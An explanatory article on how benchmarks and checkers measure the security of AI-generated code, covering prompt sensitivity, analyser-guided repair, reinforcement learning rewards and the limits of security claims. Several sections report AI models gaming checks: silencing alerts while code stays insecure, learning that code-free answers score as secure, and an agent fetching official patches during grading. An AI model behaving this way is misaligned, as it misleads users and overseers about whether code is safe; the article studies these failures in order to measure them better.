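Claude Fable 5 avoided 38% of the vulnerabilities at least once, 25% on average and 12% every time. The agent's code worked at all three sizes for 83% of the vulnerabilities, so broken code is not the main reason the 12% figure is low.

Success at one size is some evidence that a model has fully understood a vulnerability, although Wu and colleagues write that it is none. When Claude Fable 5 succeeded on one version of a task, it also succeeded on another version of the same task about 65% of the time, compared with its average of 25%. If its successes had been independent, it would have avoided fewer than 2% of the vulnerabilities at all three sizes. Each agent tried each version only once, so some of the inconsistency may come from ordinary variation between attempts rather than from the size of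 the task.

Taking the best result from several models is as generous as taking the best of several attempts. At least one of the six agents succeeded on 44% of the tasks, but all six succeeded on only 4%. A team could approach 44% only if it could tell which agent's answer to use.

### A reminder about security

In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues added one sentence to LSCBench's task descriptions, asking for an implementation that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities, as well as functional. They then reran four of the agents on all the tasks.

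| | Worked, no reminder | Worked, with reminder | Joint pass rate, no reminder | Joint pass rate, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 87.6% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 87.6% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 91.8% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 70.4% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

For three of the agents, the sentence reminding them about security raised the joint pass rate by 15 to 22 points with almost no loss of working code. Without it, the four agents were less than seven points apart. The main LSCBench score therefore substantially understates what these three agents can do for a user who asks for security, though it may still be a fair measure for users who don't ask. Even with the reminder, most answers failed, and results hardly improved on the weaknesses that depend on unstated policies.

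Kabanov's study found a much smaller effect. Lagonsin reports that a prompt to follow security best practice added only 1 to 8 points on tasks inside existing projects. Asking the models to reason harder didn't improve security and halved the number of working solutions. Having the model describe likely threats before writing code raised the joint pass rate to 43–49%, and a security review afterwards raised it to 47–56%. These steps made the process four to five times as expensive.

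The two studies used different tasks, different prompts and mostly different models, so neither alone can establish how large an effect a reminder has. But a score is incomplete without the exact prompt, and comparing a model that received a reminder with one that didn't could easily reverse their ranking.

### One changed character

Much smaller changes can also affect the verdict. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, made random changes to CWEval's prompts. Each change altered one or three characters or replaced a whole token (a short piece of text that a model processes). They made 18 changes for each token in a prompt, so a prompt of 100 tokens produced 1,800 variants.

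One task was to unpack an archive into a folder. Given the original prompt, DeepSeek-Coder, an open model, wrote code to check that every file would stay inside the folder. When the researchers introduced a typo unrelated to security, changing "otherwise," to "otherwiseV", the model left out this check, so a malicious archive could overwrite files elsewhere.

The researchers ran the models at temperature 0, a setting at which a model always chooses the most likely next token. To check whether chance explained the changes, they repeated the original prompts three times, and the verdict varied for only 2 of 324 prompts. So a benchmark can give the same result on every run and still depend on arbitrary choices of wording. The effect also appeared at a higher temperature, where the researchers compared ten answers per prompt.

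Most individual changes had no effect on the verdict, and some made insecure code secure. Sternfeld and colleagues found that changes did more harm than good, but they measured harm as a share of cases that had originally passed and improvement as a share of those that had failed. These rates alone don't show that the original prompts gave inflated scores. Suppose 30% of tasks pass, and a typo makes 10% of these fail and 5% of the others pass. The harm rate is twice the improvement rate, yet the pass rate rises from 30% to 30.5% because more tasks had failed to begin with.

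The main experiments covered three open models with 30 to 70 billion parameters, so the latest commercial models may be less sensitive to wording. Benchmark developers could test this by running each task with several equivalent wordings and publishing the range of scores as well as the average.

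## When the check becomes the target

Security checks can be used to improve code as well as grade it. A tool can send a check's findings back to the model for repair, or training can reward the model for answers that pass. If the same check then grades the result, the score is subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimizes for it directly.

### Four ways to lose an alert

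The simple pattern rule flags the made-up `whois` function from earlier because it calls `subprocess.check_output(command, shell=True)`. Each of these replacements gets rid of the alert:

| Replacement | Result on Linux |
|---|---|
| `subprocess.check_output(["whois", "--", domain])` | The lookup works, and no command interpreter reads the visitor's text |
| `os.popen(command).read()` | The lookup works, but so does the attack, because `os.popen` also uses the command interpreter |
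| `subprocess.check_output(command)` | The function crashes, because Python looks for a program whose name is the whole text |

The first version removes the flaw, the second keeps it in a different form, and the third removes it but no longer does what the function was meant to do. Real analysers also have rules for `os.popen`, but they have gaps elsewhere. A model can write the version that crashes without being deceptive, since deleting `shell=True` is the most literal response to the alert.

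An alert can also disappear from code that was secure all along. This raises the score without making anything safer.

A change that fixes one vulnerability can introduce another. In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) had five models complete ten tasks in four programming languages, then tried three prompting strategies and extra training on secure examples. According to CodeQL, SQL injection disappeared. But some repairs introduced new weaknesses, often faulty input validation in the code meant to clean the input. A check for SQL injection alone would have counted these repairs as successes.

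### Showing alerts to the model

Lunghi and colleagues measured how analysers performed on three benchmarks in order to find out whether alerts can help a model write secure code. They compared several strategies:

- Steering runs Semgrep after every line. If there is an alert, it deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert and some advice to the prompt, and lets the model continue.
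- Comment works similarly but puts the alert into the code as a comment.
- FDSP waits for a finished program, then has the model repair it until the analyser reports nothing. The researchers ran one version with Bandit and one with Semgrep.
- Self-Refine has the model criticise and revise its own code without an analyser, so it served as a control.

The benchmarks' own checks then tested the programs independently of the analysers. On RiskyPy, where analysers flag most programs, testing the four analyser-guided versions with three models gave 12 comparisons. The share of programs that worked and raised no analyser alerts rose significantly in all 12, by 12 to 48 percentage points. According to RiskyPy's judge, a language model, the share of working and secure programs rose significantly in only two, both with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash.

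The results for Steering show how the two measures came apart:

| Share of tasks on RiskyPy | Working, no alerts: before | After | Working and secure: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 10.0% | 57.1% | 52.5% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19.2% | 44.3% | 34.7% | 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 17.8% | 39.7% | 31.5% | 28.8% |

Guidance more than doubled the analysers' score for both Qwen models, taking it from too low to too high, while the judge's score fell slightly but not significantly. For DeepSeek's model, the analysers greatly exaggerated the improvement, but their final score was still below the judge's. Before guidance, they had flagged so many secure programs that much of the apparent improvement was probably a drop in false alarms.

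DeepSeek's improvement from 52.5% to 64.4% is good evidence that alerts can help. Steering made some programs stop working, but the gain in security outweighed this. FDSP with Bandit did slightly better, at 66.2%, but needed almost six times as many tokens. Much of the benefit may come from having the model revise its code, since Self-Refine reached 63.5% without any analyser.

The Qwen models had trouble with repairs that require restructuring, such as removing `eval`, which usually means rewriting the code around it. DeepSeek's model solved 21 of 33 such cases and broke none, while Qwen2.5-72B solved 2 of 63 and broke 23.

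### What "Silenced" means

To see what happened to individual alerts, Lunghi and colleagues compared each steered program with the one the model had written without guidance. They counted one case for every rule that had interrupted a program, across all three benchmarks:

| Outcome | Meaning | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | The alert is gone, and the program works and is secure | 64 | 15 | 1 |
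| Silenced | The alert is gone and the program works, but it is still insecure | 28 | 20 | 9 |
| Broke | The program worked without guidance but no longer does | 32 | 51 | 24 |
| Did nothing | The alert remains, or the program was secure without guidance | 220 | 204 | 60 |
| Already broken | The program didn't work without guidance either | 10 | 30 | 12 |

A verdict of "Silenced" applies to the whole program, so the researchers warn that it doesn't necessarily mean the model hid a vulnerability. If a model properly removes an unsafe `eval` but the program also allows path traversal, the `eval` case counts as Silenced. The figures for Silenced and Broke are therefore upper bounds, and those for Solved are lower bounds. For DeepSeek's model, at most 8% of the cases involved a flaw that had merely changed form.

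### Obeying an alert that is wrong

BaxBench requires servers to accept connections from any network address, but Semgrep has a rule against this. Steering's prompt told the models to follow advice only if it didn't conflict with the task. Yet the models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases where this rule interrupted a program that had worked without guidance. A server changed this way typically accepts connections only from inside its own container, so nobody outside can use it.

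For DeepSeek's model, Steering lowered the share of servers that both worked and withstood the attacks from 39% to 29%, though two other measures made it look like progress. The share of servers flagged fell from 34% to 4%, and the share successfully attacked fell from 32% to 22%. The share that worked also fell, from 66% to 48%. With the Bandit version of FDSP, no attack succeeded, because only 2.4% of the servers worked.

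Lunghi and colleagues point out that human developers tend to ignore warnings after too many false alarms, which at least leaves the code intact. Models sometimes ignore warnings too. When a rule flagged requests to web addresses chosen while the program runs, which many of the tasks required, DeepSeek's model kept these requests in 53% of cases. But telling models to put the task first was clearly not enough, so the researchers recommend removing alerts that contradict the specification before they reach a model.

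### Reworded prompts

The three methods that Tessa and colleagues re-examined rely on analysers to different degrees. SVEN and SafeCoder use CodeQL to grade their results. PromSec relies on its analyser much more, because it uses the same tool, Bandit for Python or SpotBugs for Java, both to determine when to stop revising the prompt and to grade the result.

Besides applying a joint rule, Tessa and colleagues repeated each method's own evaluation with reworded prompts. They used the beginner's questions mentioned earlier, and prompts that reversed any security advice, so that "validate inputs" became "disable input validation".

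| Pass rate in the method's own evaluation | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 93.7% | 89.0% | 88% |
| Beginner's questions | about 85% | 86.3% | 90% |
| Reversed advice | about 81% | 80.6% | 95% |

The beginner's questions are the fairer test, because a model that writes less secure code after reading "disable input validation" may simply be following the instruction. SVEN still lost nine points on the questions, although the task was the same.

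PromSec's pass rate rose with all nine changes that the researchers tried, including comments that recommended insecure practices. The researchers suggest that a more confusing prompt leads to more rounds of repair, and so more chances to satisfy Bandit. In their joint evaluation, which used other tasks, PromSec's pass rate with CodeQL rose from 98.5% to 99.4% with reversed advice, but the share of programs that passed the unit tests fell from 13.3% to 3.1%.

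Security gains can also survive changes to a prompt's wording. Sun and colleagues made small changes directly to models' parameters, using 710 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. They used CodeQL to grade the results but not as the training target. On the nine weaknesses in the training data, the security pass rate improved by 15–25%, and the gains stayed largely stable when the researchers varied a SQL injection prompt. The gains were less reliable on 17 other weaknesses, which CodeQL detects with a separate set of rules. The edited models also got worse at ordinary programming tasks, although further training recovered much of this loss.

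### Security as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a task, a checker scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In *SecureCodeRL* (2026), a program that passes its functional tests loses part of its score if Bandit reports a serious problem. Over thousands of tasks, the model can learn to exploit any gap in the checker.

*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) reports one such gap in a reward based on CodeGuru, Amazon's static analyser. Models learned that an answer without code always counts as secure. The researchers then gave the full reward only to answers that contained code and raised no alerts. A refusal without code earned 0.8, because some requests should be refused.

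They first trained the models on worked examples of security reasoning, then used reinforcement learning. These are the results for a model with 14 billion parameters, with SafeCoder's method applied to the same model for comparison:

| Share of secure code | Checker | Original model | PurpCode | SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval | CodeGuru | 64.9% | 76.6% | 74.4% |
| Prompts from rival teams | CodeGuru | 47.9% | 79.3% | 67.9% |
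| CodeLMSec | CodeQL | 39.6% | 98.4% | 97.9% |
| CWEval, Python only | Tests that run the code | 48.0% | 52.0% | 20.0% |

PurpCode's largest gain was measured with CodeQL, which was not used in the reward. This is evidence that training taught the model more than CodeGuru's peculiarities. But one static analyser is not a very independent check on another. Lunghi and colleagues found that Semgrep's and Bandit's alerts on RiskyPy rose and fell together, because the two tools share rules for the most common patterns.

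The gain on CWEval was four points. All the CWEval figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests that there were 25 tasks and that the gain was just one task. The model had reached 52% before reinforcement learning. The gap between the two checks is even wider for SafeCoder, which got a near-perfect score from CodeQL but fell 28 points on CWEval. It also did much worse on ordinary programming tasks, so broken code probably explains a good part of that fall.

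Another option is to train a model to be the checker. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) does this in its method, SecCoderX. The reward model performs a targeted check, because it is given the weakness each task is likely to provoke and looks for that one. On four collections of labelled code, it had an average recall of 81% and a precision of 59%. To discourage empty answers, the reward also depends on whether the new code resembles the original model's answer in length and structure.

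Wu, Du and colleagues graded the results with CyberSecEval's analyser and CWEval's tests, using a combined score that credits each secure answer in proportion to how well it works. On CyberSecEval, where a language model judged how well the code worked, this score rose by three to five points for the three models they trained. On CWEval, it rose by 3.9 points for one model and 1.4 for another, and fell by 0.9 for the third. These gains are small, but two other methods, SafeCoder and ProSec, did much worse. Both raised the security pass rate on CyberSecEval for all three models but lowered the combined score on CWEval for all three.

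### Rewards based on running the code

Neither static analysers nor learned judges observe what a program does when it runs. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FALCON, a checker that does. A language model writes attack scripts without stating what should happen. FALCON runs them and records the program's behaviour, discarding scripts that would cause the forbidden effect themselves. It then applies fixed rules to detect signs of a successful attack, and a language model can decide the unclear cases.

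To compare FALCON with other checkers, the researchers had GPT-5.4-mini repair its answers to CWEval's tasks over five rounds. Each checker guided a separate run, and CWEval's own tests stayed hidden.

| Checker guiding the repairs | Gain in its own pass rate | Gain in working and secure code on the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 33.3 points | 25.2 points |
| Language model reading the code | 16.0 points | 0 |
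| Model-written tests with expected results | 11.8 points | −1.7 points |
| CodeQL | 5.0 points | 6.7 points |

The language model reported a large improvement that didn't exist. In a separate test, three language-model judges wrongly flagged 37% to 51% of secure cases, so many of the "repairs" probably addressed problems that weren't there. CodeQL is an exception to the usual pattern because the hidden gain was larger than the one it reported, although it helped with only a few programs.

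Le and colleagues also used these kinds of checker in the training rewards for two small models. Half of each reward came from functional tests and half from the security checker. REAL is an existing reward based on a static analyser, and SecCodePRM is a learned judge.

| Working and secure code on separate tests | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| REAL | 38.8% | 57.1% |
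| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| REAL and SecCodePRM together | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |

Every model kept improving on the measure used to train it. With REAL or SecCodePRM alone, the smaller model's results on the separate tests eventually fell while its reward was still rising, as Goodhart's law predicts. Combining the two didn't help, but adding FALCON to either one did, and brought the larger model to between 71% and 77%. The weaker checkers were therefore still useful once FALCON tied them to the program's behaviour.

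The researchers were testing their own method, FALCON, and CWEval suits it because the weaknesses CWEval tests for have effects that a script can observe. When they used FALCON with agents working in real projects on SusVibes, the joint pass rate rose by only three to five percentage points. GPT-5.4's rate, for example, rose from 20.3% to 25.3%.

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested in *SecureVibe* whether such gains extend to weaknesses absent from the training data. They first taught Qwen 3.5 35B to plan for security risks and write its own security tests, then trained it on tasks with executable functional and security tests. In one version, the model received a reward of 0.5 for code that passed only the functional tests and 1 for code that passed both kinds. In the other, it learned to imitate a copy of itself that had received hints about the vulnerability.

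| Tasks with weaknesses absent from training | Original model: worked | Worked and secure | After training: worked | Worked and secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 from SusVibes, trained with hints | 16 | 6 | 30 | 15 |
| 140 from BaxBench, trained with rewards | 44 | 15 | 55 | 25 |

The table shows the better version for each benchmark, with counts calculated from the published percentages. Part of the gain came from writing more working code, but the share of working code that was secure also rose, from 38% to 50% on SusVibes and from 34% to 45% on BaxBench. Training didn't harm general programming ability. Every trained version beat the original model on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of ordinary software repairs.

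The training tasks were somewhat similar to the ones used for grading. Some came from the pipeline that von Arx and colleagues built to produce BaxBench-style tasks, and the researchers made the rest with SusVibes' method, removing any that also appeared in SusVibes. But the grading used different tests and covered different weaknesses, so the result is much stronger evidence than a higher score from the checker that supplied the reward.

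Even with better tests, an agent can take shortcuts. Wang and colleagues noticed that the agent often searched online for a project's original security patch while working on SusVibes. They had to forbid this during grading, because an agent that copies the official patch will pass even the most thorough attack tests without having learned to write secure code.

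## From passed checks to a claim of security

Suppose a model completes every task in a benchmark and the checker finds no flaws. No result could better support the claim that the model writes secure code, so this case shows the most that the benchmark could prove.

### What a clean result rules out

Let *p* be the share of the model's programs that are insecure. If *n* programs are a random sample and the checker misses nothing, all of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high *p* makes this unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which the probability falls to 5%:

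(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

CWEval has 119 tasks. If a model writes one program per task and none fail, the 95% upper bound on its rate of insecure programs is 3/119, or about 2.5%. If the true rate were higher, a result with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time.

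A 2.5% rate would still give an application with 50 independently written functions a 72% chance (1 − 0.975⁵⁰) of having at least one insecure function. Bringing the upper bound on that chance below 5% would take about 2,900 clean trials instead of 119.

If the checker's recall is *r*, the bound rises to about 3/(*r* × *n*). A recall of 50% doubles it to 5%. Lunghi and colleagues measured a recall of 4.2% for two static analysers on SecEvalPlus, which would raise the bound to 60%, so a clean result would rule out very little.

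A bigger problem is that Peng and colleagues chose operations with security consequences for CWEval's tasks rather than sampling tasks at random. The 2.5% therefore doesn't apply to the code programmers usually ask for, where the true rate could be lower or much higher.

The 119 tasks are not fully independent either, since they cover only 31 weaknesses. A model that has learned to use parameterized queries will probably use them in every SQL task. If the tasks amounted to 31 independent trials, the bound would be nearly 10%. Collecting more answers per task doesn't solve this. Santos de Moura and colleagues collected 100 answers per task, or 11,900 per model. If all of a model's answers had passed, the bound would be 0.025%, but only for new answers to the same 119 tasks.

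The same formula applies to the inputs of a single program. If a server handles a million random requests without leaking anything, at most about three in a million such requests cause a leak. This limits how often ordinary users run into the flaw by accident, but not how often attackers, who choose their inputs, can exploit it.

### Why no observation shows security

Larger samples can't remove the last of these problems. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that no observation could show that a system is secure. The argument starts from what people want from security, which is that bad outcomes won't happen. A successful attack shows that a system isn't secure in this sense, but a year without attacks doesn't show that it is, because an attack could come tomorrow.

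This has different consequences for two kinds of claim:

- "All code that passes these tests is secure" gives a sufficient condition for security. A single program that passes the tests and then falls to an attack refutes it.
- "Code must have this defence to be secure" gives a necessary condition. To refute it, someone would have to find a secure program without the defence, and nobody can observe that a program is secure.

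Despite the paper's title, the claim that some code is secure can be proved false, though observation can't prove it true. The unfalsifiable claims are those about what security requires. For example, Herley mentions using a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident. This doesn't refute the claim that such passwords are insecure, since someone may still guess the password.

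Because of this asymmetry, an attack can show that a benchmark score is overstated, but it is harder to show that a test is too strict. For example, the second set of attacks by von Arx and colleagues showed that BaxBench's original tests were insufficient. But nearly all working solutions to three scenarios failed BaxBench's test for improper input validation, and if a developer replied that the missing validation was harmless, no period of safe operation could prove it. Herley warns that lists of recommended defences tend to grow, because new attacks can add to them but no observation can justify removing anything.

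A benchmark can avoid the problem by defining security as passing its tests, as Santos de Moura and colleagues do in their footnote. Anyone can then observe whether code is "secure", but code that meets this definition may still be vulnerable to attacks that the tests don't cover.

*Guarantees in Security* (Böhme, 2024) gives the example of an image-cropping tool that Google introduced on Android phones in 2018. Five years later, researchers discovered that the tool only marked part of the image as cropped and left the data in the file. Anyone who had cropped a card number out of a photo and shared the result could have revealed the number. A tester could easily have checked for this, but only after thinking of it.

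### Proofs and severe tests

One reply to Herley is that security needs proof instead of observation. The cryptographer Hugo Krawczyk, for instance, argues that no measurement can show that attacks on an encryption scheme are infeasible, so researchers need a mathematical model of the scheme and its attacker. In such a model, Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a method for agreeing on a secret key over a public connection, is provably secure as long as attackers can't solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is very hard.

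In their 2017 review, *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot answer that a proof applies to a mathematical system, and that mathematics alone can't settle whether a real system matches it. They cite a variant of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, that was successfully attacked even though it already had a security proof. The proof's model had left out differences in how real implementations report errors. An attacker could recover some of the hidden content by sending small pieces of encrypted text and observing the responses.

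According to the review, proofs are still valuable because a proof "concentrates doubt on the assumptions". If someone breaks a system that uses Diffie-Hellman, there are only a few places to look for the cause. The review adds that this helped researchers work out where the weak point might be after reports that the US National Security Agency had compromised some implementations.

Another reply is that observation can't prove any general claim, including scientific ones. The next swan could be black no matter how many white ones people have seen. Scientists still gain confidence in a claim when it survives tests that could easily have refuted it. Herley and van Oorschot see no reason to exempt security from this standard just because it has intelligent opponents.

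By this standard, the value of a passed check depends on its recall. Suppose 40% of a model's programs have the weakness under test and the checker raises no false alarms:

| Recall of the checker | Insecure programs that pass, per 100 written | All programs that pass, per 100 written | Chance that a program has the weakness after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 64 | 6% |
| 50% | 20 | 80 | 25% |
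| 10% | 36 | 96 | 38% |

If a check has a recall of 90%, a pass lowers the chance that a program has the weakness from 40% to 6%. If the recall is 10%, a pass lowers that chance only to 38%. The program "passed a security check" in both cases, so readers can't tell how much the pass lowers the risk unless the report gives the recall.

Böhme agrees that people must assume any sufficiently large system has exploitable flaws, and that good results on a benchmark don't show that a defence works in general. But Böhme thinks the gap between a proof and a real system can shrink over time, and proposes finding an attack that succeeds despite the defence, repairing both the system and the defence, and repeating the process. In the same way, a benchmark's maintainers could turn every flaw that their tests missed into a new test. The tests would never be complete, but they would keep getting harder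 to pass with insecure code.

### Estimating what remains unfound

Testing can't show that nothing is left to find, but it may give a rough estimate of how much is left. Ecologists have a similar problem when they catch a thousand insects in a forest and want to know how many species they missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to fuzzing, in which a tool generates huge numbers of inputs and runs a program on each. It treats each input as an insect and the program's behaviour on that input, such as the path it takes through the code, as the insect's species.

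Suppose a fuzzer sends 1,000 random file names to a download function, with these made-up results:

| Behaviour | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Returns the file | 700 |
| Reports that the file doesn't exist | 240 |
| Refuses access | 45 |
| Rejects the name as too long | 7 |
| Eight other behaviours, once each | 8 |

The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed while breaking German codes in the Second World War, is

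probability that the next input causes a new behaviour ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

Here *f*₁ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once and *n* is the number of inputs. The estimate is 8/1,000, or 0.8%. This makes sense because if we remove one of the 1,000 inputs at random, there is an 8/1,000 chance that its behaviour doesn't appear among the other 999, so it would have been new to someone who had seen only those.

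If no input has exposed a flaw so far, an input that exposes one would count as a new behaviour. The 0.8% is therefore also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes a flaw.

Böhme tried this on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used library for reading images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths and no crashes. It had taken 447 of the paths only once, so the estimate was 447/63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to 0.8 in a million.

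If the inputs were a random sample, the 3/*n* rule would give a much lower limit for crashes alone after 12 hours, about 5 in 100 million. But Good-Turing also shows whether the fuzzer is still finding new behaviour. A tester who sees no crashes and few new paths has some reason to stop or to try another method.

A related formula estimates how many paths are still undiscovered, using *f*₂, the number of paths seen exactly twice:

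undiscovered paths ≈ *f*₁² / (2 × *f*₂)

After 12 hours *f*₂ was 70, which gives about 1,430 undiscovered paths and a total of about 6,370. By 24 hours the estimated total had fallen to about 5,200. But after a week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, so the 24-hour estimate was too low, and the 12-hour estimate was probably about 1,000 too high.

These estimates depend on several assumptions:

- They cover only inputs that the fuzzer can generate. If a flaw needs a longer file name than the fuzzer ever produces, the estimate ignores it. Similarly, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Reachable Coverage*, point out that a fuzzer can't find bugs in code it can't reach.
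- The checker must recognise the flaw. Böhme's experiment used AddressSanitizer, which detects memory errors. It wouldn't notice a server that sends one customer another customer's invoice.
- The probability of each behaviour must stay about the same throughout the run.

Many popular fuzzers violate the last assumption by design. These "greybox" fuzzers keep inputs that reached new code and create variations of them, so they get better at finding some flaws over time. In *STADS*, Böhme expected this effect to fade and found that the estimates were still reasonably accurate. Three years later, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) reported that such estimates substantially understate the risk. When the estimated risk reaches an acceptable level, an engineer might still need to test for orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk does.

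For fuzzers that don't adapt, the error goes the other way, and the estimate is too high. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) explains that testers often count pieces of code instead of whole paths, so a single input that enters a new part of the program can add a thousand singletons. In the paper's example, the Good-Turing estimate of a probability rises above 10. The paper's method counts the inputs that reached singletons instead of the singletons themselves, so its estimate can never exceed 1. Across eight programs, its median error was about a fifth of Good-Turing's.

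The new method's estimates for bugs were still far from exact. In four programs with known crashes, it overestimated the risk of a crash by a factor of roughly 40 to 350, compared with roughly 120 to 3,600 for Good-Turing. Underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it, which mostly wastes testing time. For greybox fuzzing, Lee and Böhme found that one existing method's estimates were on average at least 100 times too low on every program.

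Even long fuzzing can miss a simple flaw. Böhme's 2024 paper mentions Suricata, a program that detects network intrusions. Suricata had been fuzzed for years, but only a careful manual audit found a one-line division by zero that an attacker could have used to disrupt the service.

The Good-Turing estimate could also show how incomplete a benchmark's list of weaknesses is. Suppose reviewers read 500 randomly chosen programs written by a model, record every kind of flaw, and find six kinds only once. The chance that the next program contains a kind of flaw they haven't seen is then about 6/500, or 1.2%. The estimate would cover only flaws the reviewers can recognise, but it would be better than assuming the list is complete.

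### What a proof about generated code covers

Formal verification uses mathematical reasoning to check a program's possible runs without trying every input. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a study in which Tihanyi and colleagues applied it to 331,000 C programs written by nine models. They found at least 62.07% of the programs vulnerable, with only minor differences between the models.

With so many programs, the sampling error is less than 0.2 percentage points in either direction. It is harder to settle whether the programs resemble what people ask for and what "vulnerable" means. An arithmetic overflow in a small exercise is a real error, but an attacker may have no way to exploit it. The words "at least" are still appropriate, because programs without a reported error may have flaws that the verification didn't cover.

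The same limit applies when verification succeeds. This made-up C function returns the balance of a bank account:

```c
int balance(const int *accounts, int i) {
    if (i < 0 || i >= 100) return -1;
    return accounts[i];
}
```

A verifier can prove that the function never reads outside a list of 100 accounts, whatever the value of `i`. This is much stronger than passing any practical number of tests, since `i` can take more than four billion values on a typical computer. But the proof assumes that the caller supplies a list with at least 100 entries. The function also doesn't check who is making the request, so if a web page passes `i` straight from the visitor, any visitor can read any account's balance.

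To rule this out, someone would have to state the rule that users may see only their own accounts, give the function the user's identity, and prove that the code follows the rule. A language model might write the code, the property and the proof. If it omits the rule, all three could be consistent while the account is still open to everyone.

Experts can also overlook security properties. In 2013 researchers proved that seL4, the small core of an operating system, keeps information confidential. The proof took 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of code, and Böhme calls it a milestone, but it didn't cover timing. About four years later, the Spectre attack appeared. It exploits the way processors run code in advance to save time, which causes small timing differences that can reveal secrets.

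A proof's assumptions can fail as well. Böhme describes a study of two security architectures with formal proofs, in which researchers identified nine assumptions and showed how an attacker could exploit each one. A verified program can therefore be secure against everything in its specification and still be insecure in use. The advantage of a proof over a passed test is that its properties and assumptions are written down, so other people can look for what they miss.

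### What targeted checks do support

Targeted checks can refute a claim of security. If a company claims that its model's code is free of SQL injection vulnerabilities, one generated program that lets an attacker read its database through SQL injection proves the company wrong. As Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues put it, a working exploit is its own proof, unlike a successful defence.

Narrow checks can also catch regressions, where an old flaw returns. For this purpose, a team only has to show that an attack that used to fail still fails, which requires neither a random sample nor a complete list of weaknesses. The team can keep every attack that has ever worked against its software and rerun them all after changing the code or the model.

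Comparing models is another good use of these checks, because all the models face the same tasks and attacks. Von Arx and colleagues found that models ranked in the same order under two different sets of attacks. But a ranking applies only to the kinds of weakness tested, and an overall score can hide large differences between those kinds.

CWE-bench, the benchmark by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, shows this for agents that repair vulnerabilities. It has 250 tasks in ten classes of weakness. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest overall score, 67.1%, and GPT-6 Astra is fourth with 64.2%, but each is the sole leader in three of the ten classes. The ranking also depends on which tasks are used. Gemini 4 Argon comes first on the 100 public tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Meta's Muse Wonder tie for first on the other 150.

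A team that mostly needs to repair cryptographic code would do better with GPT-6 Astra, the strongest on that class of tasks, than with the overall leader. But each class has only 17 to 40 tasks, so small leads within a class could easily be due to chance.

### Making a defensible claim

Santos de Moura and colleagues write in their abstract that newer models "become safer in absolute terms". Given the definition in their footnote, it would be more exact to say that each family's newest models wrote code that worked and passed CWEval's targeted attack tests more often than its oldest models did, since that is what the experiment measured.

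A company that wants to advertise its model has more reason to be vague. Suppose it announces:

> Model X writes secure code 95% of the time.

The same results might support this statement:

> The company drew 400 tasks at random from customers' requests in September, all for features that query a database or open a file. Model X wrote one program for each, without a reminder about security. Of the 400 programs, 372 worked, and 352 (88%) also withstood SQL injection and path traversal attacks. In a separate trial, the same attacks succeeded against 45 of 50 programs that reviewers had found vulnerable to one of the two. The company did not test for other weaknesses.

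The 95% is the share of working programs that withstood the attacks (352 of 372). The longer statement gives the joint pass rate and both counts, so readers can calculate either figure.

Stating the recall lets readers estimate how many insecure programs the attacks missed. The attacks caught 20 working programs. If their recall is 90% and none of the 20 was a false alarm, there were probably about 22 insecure programs, so about two of the 352 that passed have one of these flaws. A trial with only 50 programs can't measure recall precisely. The true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%, which would mean between one and six missed programs. If it were only 50%, the attacks would have missed about 20.

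The source of the tasks determines how far the result applies. Because the company drew them at random, the 88% has a margin of error of about three percentage points for similar requests that month. If its engineers had picked the tasks by hand, the margin wouldn't apply to any larger set of requests. The statement also names both weaknesses tested, so a customer worried about authorization can see that the company didn't test it.

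The longer statement also meets Herley's requirement that a claim include the conditions that would count as evidence against it. The company would have to correct its figures if someone repeated the trial and got a much lower rate, or read the 352 programs and found path traversal in 40 of them. A promise of security against "a sufficiently motivated attacker" is much harder to test, because nobody can establish when an attacker has been motivated enough.

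The recall figure is often missing because measuring it requires an independent set of insecure programs. A company that hasn't measured recall should say so and present the pass rate as an upper limit. If it needs a short headline, it could still write "88% of programs worked and withstood SQL injection and path traversal attacks".
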